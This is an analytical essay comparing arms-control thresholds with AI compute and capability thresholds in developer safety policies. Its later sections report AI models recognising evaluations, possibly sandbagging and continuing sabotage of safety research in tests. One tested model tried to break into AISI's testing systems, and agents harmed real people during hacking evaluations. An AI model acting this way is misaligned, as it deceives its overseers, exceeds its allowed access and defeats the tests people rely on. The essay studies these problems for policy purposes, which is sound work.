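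The usefulness of a compute threshold depends mainly on where a dangerous capability would appear first. If it appears in the largest models, the threshold will catch the first one, and its developer will have some time to prepare before models trained with less compute catch up. The threshold does not cover those later models, and it could miss the first one if a small team found an unusually efficient method.

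### Proposals for much lower international caps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a finished model. A run at the 10^24 limit costs around a million dollars. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute. The agreement would let people keep using models that already existed.

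The institute says that nobody knows how much compute a dangerously capable system would need, and it does not claim that danger begins at 10^24. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. It also believes that today's frontier models do not yet pose the kind of danger that concerns it. Critics can therefore fairly object that a cap would prohibit many useful models without anyone knowing how much compute makes a model dangerous. The institute accepts that a cap set too low would waste a great deal of value, but considers one set too high far worse.

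Developers would also have much more reason to cheat on a cap than on a reporting requirement, because exceeding the cap would mean losing the model. The proposal would require countries to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The institute admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find groups that small, but calculates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. Rahman found that developers could in principle avoid compute thresholds by spreading training across many small sites, so regulators would need other ways to detect such training.

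Lowering the compute threshold also would not stop it from becoming less effective as training methods improve. Barnett warns that if they keep improving, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, which would make compute limits unworkable. The institute's agreement therefore also restricts research into better methods. Governments would find that harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because they would have to track researchers, who could move to a country that refuses inspection.

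## Which kinds of cutoff resisted evasion

Nobody has yet shown that an AI developer designed a model to stay under a compute threshold, though those thresholds are new. The seven older cutoffs all changed what engineers built, but some left much more of the original danger than others.

| Cutoff | Counted quantity | Designers' response | Who measured | Error | Revisions | The danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
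| Warships, 1922–1936 | Standard tonnage, gun calibre | Built to 10,000 tons; understated weights | Each navy, for its own ships | Up to about 30% | New treaties in 1930 and 1936 | Britain, the United States and Japan began no battleships from 1923 to 1936; rivalry moved to cruisers |
| Missile exports, since 1987 | Range and payload | Advertised 280 or 290 km | The exporting government | Perhaps 8% in range, for outsiders | Extended in 1993; members could not agree on drones | Several programmes ended; four countries deployed missiles over 1,000 km |
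| Iraq's missiles, 1991–2003 | Range, later also diameter and engines | Designed for 149.7 km; widened the missile once inspectors left | UN inspectors on site | Tiny for diameter; large for range | Inspectors added design limits | Contained until 1998, then growing |
| Nuclear tests, since 1976 | Yield | Tested near 138 kilotons | Each side, from distant seismometers | A factor of two, later about 14% | None to the number | Very large tests stopped; warhead design continued |
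| US–Soviet missiles, 1972–2019 | Silo size, weight, throw-weight, range | SS-19, SS-25, RS-26 | Satellites and radar; inspectors from the late 1980s | About 10% in volume, before data exchanges | New treaties in 1979, 1987 and 1991 | Warheads multiplied under SALT; the 1987 ban removed 2,692 missiles |
| Uranium, since 1954 | Enrichment; in Iran also stock and centrifuges | Fuel at 19.75%; Iran just under 20% | IAEA inspectors | Under 1% for Iran's stocks | 20% line dropped in 1958, later restored | Less bomb-grade fuel in reactors; Iran contained until 2019 |
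| AI chips, since 2022 | Speed, then density and memory bandwidth | H800, H20 | The manufacturer; an American laboratory since 2026 | Almost none | Nearly every year | Weaker chips in China, but strong Chinese models |
| Training compute, since 2023 | Operations | None proven | The developer | 30% allowed in the EU | None to the EU figure | Too early to tell |

The entries in the last column are judgements, because nobody can observe the fleets or missiles that would have existed without the rules.

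### What the limit counted

Engineers found a limit hardest to design around when no other feature could make up for what the limit took away. A battleship's guns, armour and engines all add weight, so the 35,000-ton limit left Nelson 9 knots slower than the ship Britain had wanted. Software could not restore the processing units Nvidia had disabled in the H20, although DeepSeek used software to work around the H800's slow links. Missile range is much easier to recover, since any missile flies farther with a lighter warhead.

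Cruisers do not fit this explanation. Their weight was as hard to replace as a battleship's, yet Japan reported a false tonnage for Mogami, which exceeded the declared figure by 29 per cent. If engineers cannot get around a limit lawfully, a government that badly wants the capability has little choice but to cheat, so limits that are hard to avoid need better verification.

Limiting several quantities also helped, provided that exceeding any one of them broke the rule. The 2022 chip rule applied only to chips that exceeded two limits, so Nvidia could comply by reducing only one figure. Iran's deal had separate caps on enrichment, stockpile and centrifuges, and Iran kept to all three until a year after the United States withdrew. SALT II, the exception, limited four measurements separately, but the two governments had never agreed on the old missile's figures, so they could not settle the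 dispute over the SS-25.

### Capability clauses and broad standards

The missile export rules apply to what a design can do, whatever the missile is called. They did not settle the status of the Iskander-E, because Russia decides how to classify its own exports. A similar test worked in Iraq, where the 2003 expert panel calculated the Al Samoud 2's range from design data and rejected the missile without having to argue about test loads. The panel's access to the data and its independence from Iraq matter at least as much as the wording of the rule.

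A clause of this kind leaves part of the decision until after the engineers have done their work. Kaplow (2012) argues in *General Characteristics of Rules* that working out the detail in advance costs more at the start but is worthwhile if the law will apply to many similar acts. Arms control applies to a few governments that each make a few large decisions, so on cost alone it should favour standards, which leave the detail until later, if there were a court to apply them.

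Canfil argues that broad wording can work even without a court, and supports this with two historical cases and the satellite experiment. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has fewer than 350 words, bans the use in war of poisonous "or other gases" and anything analogous. In 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces were using powerful new kinds of tear gas. American officials replied that the gas was not meant to kill. By 1969 the Nixon administration wanted to join the protocol, but its own review found that most legal opinion was against the American reading that the ban did not cover tear gas. Only Australia and Portugal openly supported that reading. In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of tear gas in war, apart from some defensive uses.

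The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists banned substances by their chemical structure, but it also bans any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon. In 2018 attackers in England used novichok, a Russian nerve agent that was not on the lists, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The attack was still illegal under the broader ban, although Canfil concludes that Russia had found a loophole. The lists mainly determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check. This arrangement is better than Canfil allows, because the broad ban covers new weapons while the precise lists make inspection practical. The missile exporters did something similar in 1993, when they added a judgement about the buyer's intentions to their limits on range and payload.

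Tear gas was also a fairly easy test of broad wording. The American military valued it for clearing tunnels, but it was not going to decide the war, and the government wanted something in return for giving it up.

### Measuring from a distance

Negotiators could prevent some disputes by setting a limit well clear of the measurement error. Under the 150-kiloton test ban, Soviet designers tested just below the limit while American officials used estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two, so accusations were almost certain. Treaties of that period relied on "national technical means of verification", in practice mostly satellites, radar and seismometers. *Legitimacy*, a chapter published by SIPRI, points out that none of the treaties defined the phrase.

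Better measurement makes violations easier to prove, but it does not stop designers from approaching a limit, as the H20 showed. It also lets a law-abiding designer use up the safety margin.

How much error a treaty can tolerate depends on how large a violation would have to be to matter. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 British Admiralty paper which held that inspectors were unnecessary for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. Small excesses of tonnage might escape notice, but a "large excess would be readily detected". That was a reasonable view of battleships, which took years to build in open yards. It was less safe for cruisers, because the limit applied to each country's combined tonnage. Japan understated the weight of four cruisers by modest amounts, which together gave it enough tonnage for a fifth.

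### Measuring on site

The best evidence for inspections comes from Iraq, where the 150 km limit stayed the same while inspectors came and went. The American and Soviet governments also argued much less about new types of missile once START I let them weigh each other's missiles. But the pause in battleship building by Britain, the United States and Japan held without inspectors, as did the test limit, as far as anyone can tell.

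*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers an explanation based on 24 military technologies. Governments found agreement easiest when the military version looked different from the civilian one and the technology had few other uses, as with long-range missiles. Civilian and military nuclear work look alike, but the industry is specialised enough for governments to accept inspectors without exposing much else. Drones and cyber weapons resemble civilian products and have many uses, and almost no agreements cover them. Vaynman and Volpe studied how technology affects the design of agreements, not whether engineers evaded them afterwards. Still, missile exporters had difficulty agreeing on drones, which fits their account.

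Inspection also has a cost for the country that allows it. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government could use the information to attack. Their model can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that keeping to a deal is worth 10 to a government. Building a banned weapon in secret for a year costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would leave the government 40 better off than being caught. A year of cheating then gains it, on average:

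0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7

The government loses the benefits of the deal if the weapon succeeds and becomes known, or if monitors detect the work first. If monitors detect unfinished work with probability p, the expected loss is:

10 × (0.2 + 0.8p)

The loss outweighs the gain only if p is at least 0.625. If success were worth 20 instead of 40, the gain from cheating would fall to 3, and p would need to be only 0.125. A deal over a decisive weapon therefore needs much closer inspection. Sometimes inspection that close would reveal so many military secrets that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. In that case no level of inspection suits both governments.

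Coe and Vaynman apply this to Saddam Hussein's Iraq. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against the regime. They conclude that if inspections had not endangered Saddam in this way, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive ones, and there would have been no war in 2003. That conclusion is too strong for the early 1990s, when Iraq secretly flight-tested the G-1 missile because it wanted to keep a banned capability.

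Negotiators can reduce the problem by choosing a measurement that reveals little besides compliance. In the INF Treaty talks, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. Its negotiators later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Measuring the diameter of an Iraqi missile had the same advantage.

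A large AI data centre is easy to find but hard to inspect safely, because the same chips may serve commercial products and military programmes. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that AI will help inspectors infer more from the records they collect. A government might therefore offer less access as monitoring technology improves, leaving its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access.

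Inspection also depends on politics. Iraq accepted inspectors after losing a war, and the Soviet Union did so after its leadership's thinking changed. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheaval inside a country can make arms control possible, and that governments that had expected deception may then risk an agreement with intensive verification. If so, treaties with inspectors may work better partly because governments sign them when they are readier to cooperate.

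### Revising the rule

Quick revision helped when officials could change the rule without the consent of those it restricted. The UN inspectors added a diameter limit by letter before Iraq had flown the wider missile, and American officials took a year to close the gap that had allowed the H800. Changing a treaty normally requires agreement from the governments it binds. Chayes and Chayes describe one way to speed this up, which is to put technical matters in an annex that members can change by vote.

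The response to novichok shows how an agent's inventor can slow its addition to the list of controlled chemicals. According to Canfil, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed new entries covering at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules. One Russian counterproposal for the same two chemical families would have covered seven. The new entries took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack in England. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a variant that was still not on the list.

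Fast revision can also weaken a limit. The United States raised South Korea's missile ceiling whenever it became too burdensome, relaxed how it treated drones when manufacturers complained, and in 2026 opened the way for sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20. Some of these changes may have been sensible, but they were political decisions that a slower procedure would have made harder.

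### Crowded limits and failed limits

A limit can reduce the danger even when designs cluster just beneath it. The H20 was designed to fit a numerical limit, but it had 15 per cent of the H100's processing power. Very large Soviet tests stopped after 1976, although a cluster of tests appeared near 138 kilotons. A rule can also fail without any clustering, as the whaling quotas did and as compute thresholds may if training methods keep improving.

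Good compliance is weak evidence of success. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that governments may comply with a treaty because it requires little change. It measures the depth of an agreement by how far governments must depart from what they would have done without it. In its model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each country punishes cheating for two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more profitable and need longer punishments. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

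The 150-kiloton limit required less change than it seems to, because both countries had nearly finished their largest warheads when it was adopted. American state laws on frontier AI require even less, since they mostly ask developers to publish and report. High compliance with these laws would be weak evidence that developers would obey a cap.

On this view, designs clustered just under a limit are a mildly encouraging sign, because a limit that stops designers must be at least somewhat hard to evade. But Japan's Mogami-class cruisers met a national tonnage limit only on paper, and the Soviet SS-19 missile complied with the agreed silo rule while carrying a far heavier payload than the SS-11.

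### Outright bans

A ban leaves no permitted activity just below a limit. The best example is the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Early that year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three on-site inspections a year as part of a ban on all tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley stresses that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not technical calculations. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

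The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France and China, which had not signed, continued until 1974 and 1980. The treaty has no inspectors, but outsiders can detect fallout from far away, and any government is able to refrain from testing. Disputes arose over a less simple clause, which forbids underground tests whose radioactive debris crosses a border.

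The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded in reducing fallout. It did much less to slow the development of new weapons, because testing moved underground. The signatories could easily obey the ban because it left them another way to test, so it is weaker evidence that bans work than its record suggests.

Lamberth and Scharre find in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that governments have generally obeyed complete bans better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. For example, the ban on poison gas before the First World War applied only to gas released from projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was technically legal. The later ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far, forbids weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and uses no technical definition, such as a limit on laser power.

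Military value may explain much of this pattern. Lamberth and Scharre observe that governments have largely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons, though far more terrible, are much more useful to them. The record on cluster munitions is consistent with this explanation. Wan, Tefera and colleagues report in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that 111 states signed the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons.

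A ban can also contain cutoffs. The INF Treaty had one at each end of its banned range, and the Oka and RS-26 missiles led to disputes over them.

### What eight cases can show

These eight cutoffs are well known partly because somebody noticed engineers working around them. Rules that nobody tried to evade attract little study, and the most successful evasions may still be secret. The comparison also leaves out limits that governments discussed but never agreed on. Between the world wars, the great powers failed to limit armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman show that Britain resisted the necessary inspections partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material.

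The eight are not a representative sample of arms control either. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Seventeen new agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s and none from the 2000s. Much of the evidence for on-site inspection comes from the 1990s, an unusually favourable period.

Eight cases are also too few to separate six explanations that tend to occur together. Iraq faced inspectors, limits on several features, and officials who could add new limits quickly. Iran's deal combined inspectors with three separate caps. The United States also helped write or negotiate nearly all of these rules, so the cases are not independent.

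Comparisons within a single case are more reliable because fewer other things change. The clearest are Iraq before and after 1998, SALT II against START I, and the chip rules of 2022 and 2023. They suggest that on-site measurement, agreed starting figures and limits that apply separately resist evasion better. Even these comparisons are imperfect. When the inspectors left Iraq, for instance, its government had also begun to recover from the shock of Husayn Kamil's defection, which had stopped most of the long-range missile work.

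## Capability thresholds for AI models

A capability threshold concerns what a finished AI model can do rather than how much compute was used to train it, much as the missile export rules concern how far a design could fly. Anthropic published the first company policy built on such thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed within a year. Each policy describes dangerous capabilities, how the company tests for them, and the safeguards it plans for models that have them.

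### What the companies have written

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth, took effect on 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. All three companies have a threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons.

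| Company | Capability | Safeguards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters on dangerous requests, checks on trusted users, security against theft of the model | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in making known biological or chemical threats | No release until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
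| Google | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and security against theft | An unnamed "governance function" |

How much a model "helps" depends on what it is compared with. Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For a second threshold, which concerns entirely new weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. These fixed baselines matter because if testers compared each new model with its latest competitors, each might add only a little, even if together they made weapons far easier to build.

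Companies do consider their competitors when deciding what to do. Google may judge the added risk of a release to be low if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public. Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, or if its competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but under the new policy, crossing a threshold no longer automatically leads to a fixed response.

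Frontier AI safety policies differ in what they leave out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eight describe conditions for halting development, and seven address elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance.

### What governments require

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet the EU AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. Companies that sign it define risk tiers by what a model can do, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. They normally bring in independent testers and send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control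 over AI.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for all four risks in the European code. One of them is close to persuasion, which OpenAI had moved out of its main framework in April 2025, as it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October, calls the result a licensing system in practice. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell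 what test result would hold back a model.

### From wording to decision

Nobody can test Anthropic's weapons threshold directly, because that would require novices to make weapons. Testers instead use proxy tasks for parts of the work, such as questions about laboratory methods, planning exercises, and trials comparing people with and without access to the model.

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had a version of the model without its safeguards. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model, the first group's plans scored 25 per cent on average and the second group's scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as high.

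Small trials measure such a ratio poorly. Suppose each group had nine people and individual scores varied by about 20 points. Each average would be uncertain by about 7 points, and the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.4 to 4.4. If the company thought a ratio of 3 was too dangerous, a result of 2.5 would not rule out a true ratio of 3.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed weaker safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. Anthropic decided that it could no longer show this, so it released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, without concluding that the model had crossed a threshold.

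Evaluators also have to estimate from the score how dangerous the model is, and nobody can check that estimate. Seismologists could calibrate their yield estimates against the 1988 Soviet test, but the equivalent for AI would be a real attack. A high score on a written plan may overstate the danger, because the planner still has to succeed in a laboratory, or understate it, because a determined group would have months to work instead of days.

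Since October 2024, Anthropic has not tied its thresholds to tests chosen in advance, because its best tests change too often. The current policy requires an argument that the risk is low, with test scores as one piece of evidence. This avoids relying on an obsolete test, but it leaves outsiders without a number to compare with the result.

### Safeguards for a capability nobody could rule out

OpenAI faced a similar decision about hacking in August 2026. The two levels in its framework are High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open up new ones. For hacking, the Critical level includes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The company must have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, even if it never plans to release the model.

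Within a few days of testing Astra, a model in development, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this capability. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day, 7 August. The company isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security controls. It also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can call in a security team. According to Constantin, the monitoring takes about 20 per cent extra computing power.

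On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Because OpenAI had applied the stronger safeguards while still uncertain, they were in place 25 days earlier than if it had waited for confirmation. But Astra already existed when OpenAI reached its first conclusion, so it may have had the capability for some time before OpenAI applied those safeguards.

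Unlike the Reagan administration's doubts about Soviet nuclear tests, OpenAI's doubt led it to take precautions at its own expense, so a false alarm would have wasted its money and time but not started a dispute.

### Five ways to come out under the line

Testers measure only as much of a model's ability as they draw out. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which it tries several times and only the best attempt is kept. A model that solves a task on 10 per cent of single tries has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent tries. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial underestimates to be low and began to track such gaps. Nothing suggests that it omitted the techniques on purpose, but a buyer with a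 harmful aim would use them. Google accepts that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than its own testers do.

Scores can also be too high because models cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the British government, looks for cheating in its capability evaluations and reported in July 2026 that it had found some in all of them. One hacking test was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model being tested kept trying, and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's testing systems.

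Another gap arises if a company tests one version of a model and releases a different one. There is no public evidence that a company has done this to get under a safety threshold, but Meta did something similar with a popularity ranking in April 2025. It submitted a version of its Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, which differed from the version people could download. Google fully assesses each new model before its first outside release, but fully assesses a later version only if it has improved in ways that could undermine the earlier judgement. A company could exploit such a rule by making a series of small updates, since ten successive improvements of 3 per cent compound to 34 per cent. Google prevents this by comparing each update with the last version it fully assessed, instead of with the previous update.

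A model can also gain abilities after its tests, when users connect it to new tools, let it compute for longer on each answer, or fine-tune it. Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates suggest that the gain from longer computing could be large. Google tries to allow for such gains by testing models with the kind of software and extra computing that users are likely to add. OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss-120B, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and found that it stayed below the High threshold. This is like filling a missile's tanks before measuring its range. The test covers only the methods the researchers knew about, and if somebody finds a better method, OpenAI cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

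A company could also split a dangerous capability across products. One might answer questions about biology while another operated laboratory software, and neither alone would help a novice enough to cross the threshold. No case has been documented, but protection against it is weak because companies mostly test one model at a time. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover all of its public models together, which at least gives its staff a chance to consider how the models could be combined.

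Finally, the company can rewrite the threshold. This has happened often.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turned its threshold for models that could survive and spread on their own into a checkpoint that leads to more testing |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stopped requiring its stronger security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
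| February 2026 | Anthropic made its strictest commitments depend on its competitors |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrowed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

The July change shows how much can depend on a definition. Anthropic counts the research threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, the cause is probably AI doing the research, and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools and the tools brought it back to normal, even though AI would then be responsible for half of the progress. This is coherent, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration and the pace in this case is steady. Anthropic also admits that the idea has been hard to measure.

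None of these changes proves that a company moved a line to get a particular model under it. The May 2025 revision comes closest, because it took effect eight days before Anthropic first released a model with the stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that misuse at that level was more likely to come from many users who had found a way around the filters than from thieves inside the company. Other revisions made the policies stricter. Anthropic added a new weapons threshold in March 2025, and Google added lower "tracked" levels in 2026 for harm that would be significant but not severe.

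### A test that the model may recognise

An AI model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. A missile flies the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, though its engineers may stage a misleading flight, as Iraq apparently did with its converted SA-2s. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during those tests, but Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software.

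AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, whereas a capability evaluation tests what it can do. The figure does not show that the model could reliably tell evaluations from ordinary use, since a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100 per cent. But the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

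A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's researchers looked for this effect by examining the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour. They found evidence linking awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company did not report how the choices changed, or by how much, so readers cannot tell whether the tests made the model look safer than it is.

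The problem is less serious for a capability threshold if the model tries its best on every task. A model might in principle underperform on purpose, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about this comes from reading models' written reasoning. Threshold decisions can also depend directly on a model's behaviour. Google has a tracked level for models that can understand their own situation and get around basic oversight. It may accept the risk of such a model if it judges the model very unlikely to be inclined to cause harm, but a test the model recognises is poor evidence of its inclinations.

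In earlier tests, AISI researchers gave models conversations in which sabotage of safety research had already begun, and measured how often they continued it. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI cautioned that models' growing awareness of tests and the small number of scenarios limit what such results can show. Opus 4.7's zero could mean that it was safer or that it was better at recognising the test.

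Developers also use models to help build the tests. IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex each helped debug its own evaluation software. In its current policy, Anthropic warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, people will have to consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence.

### Applying the lessons of older cutoffs

An AI developer needs a margin below the threshold because it has to act before a model becomes dangerous, whereas a test ban verifier needed one above the threshold to avoid false accusations. In 2023 Anthropic tried to calculate this margin. It wanted its tests to give warning while a model would still need six times as much "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) to reach the dangerous capability. It also planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so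 the margin was wider than the gap between tests. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024. One set of tests had not been designed to establish the margin, and the company concluded that nobody could yet confidently predict how large it needed to be.

Google uses "alert thresholds" that are supposed to flag a model before it could reach the main threshold between two assessments. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the main threshold, the company may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the alert was wrong, but outsiders can't tell whether Google moved the threshold to correct an error or because it was convenient.

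Taking precautions whenever a capability cannot be ruled out creates a safety margin without a formula, but this rule will soon apply to almost every new model. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A developer can keep filters for weapons questions on every model, but it would find it much harder to treat every model as if it could replace its entire research staff.

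As with the limits on chips, several measures give better protection if any one of them is enough to trigger the safeguards. If three independent tests each miss a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time, all three will miss it less than 3 per cent of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). Using several tests also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5 per cent of the time, at least one will do so about 14 per cent of the time.

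Those figures depend on the tests being independent. Three question-and-answer tests with the same weak prompting will fail together, just as analysts using the Nevada formula overestimated the yield of Soviet explosions from every seismic station's data. A better set would combine different kinds of evidence, such as a trial with human participants, tests of a fine-tuned version of the model, measurements of the model's internal activity, and reports of misuse after release. The last two do not depend on the model's answers to test questions, which it could deliberately make worse.

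Unlike Iraq in 2003, AI companies still let in outsiders largely on their own terms. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, requests one. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost no redactions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, describes Google's new lower levels as a welcome addition but the framework's governance section as thin, and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

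In November 2026 OpenAI began admitting assessors from four organisations to its offices. They examine how well OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards and monitors work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This arrangement is closer to inspection than a published test score is, but OpenAI chose the assessors and can end it.

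Access to a model's internals matters more as models learn to recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers who see only a model's answers can no longer reliably detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo, one of OpenAI's four assessors, would gain business from a rule that gave testers more access, but its argument fits the experience of START I's data exchanges.

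Repeat tests are the natural way to deal with an upgrade margin. They would work better on a fixed schedule than with each new version, because the tools around an unchanged model keep improving. Anthropic comes closest to this, publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers all of its public models, including old ones. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can respond to the results by adding filters or withdrawing the model, but it can do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

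Revision is the one feature that company policies have plenty of. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It publishes each change with an explanation, and its board must approve changes after consulting the trust. But companies are revising their own restrictions, whereas Iraq could not repeal the inspectors' diameter limit. A company could get part of the benefit of outside control by letting stricter thresholds take effect immediately, but requiring an outside review of looser ones and applying them only to models it had not yet tested.

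### Cost, secrecy and vagueness

Good tests are expensive and can be dangerous. To measure hacking ability properly, AISI gave AI agents the internet access that a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people outside the exercise. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests in August 2026 and added live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October it could resume most of its testing. Restricting the agents makes the tests safer but less like a real attack.

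Frequent testing can also make each test worse. Anthropic found that its original three-month schedule led staff to run tests often instead of improving them, so it extended the interval to six months. Frequent testing would burden smaller developers more, which is one reason to limit the heaviest requirements to the most advanced models.

Secrecy is better justified for AI thresholds than in most of the older cases. A published set of weapons questions could teach a reader something dangerous, and a developer could train its next model to do well or badly on them. Companies also want to protect their methods. Anthropic publishes a redacted report, acknowledges each redaction, and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. Employees can object, and the policy protects those who report violations, but employees also depend on the company's success. Government testers could hold the secret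 parts instead, but a government may keep the rule itself secret too, as the American framework shows.

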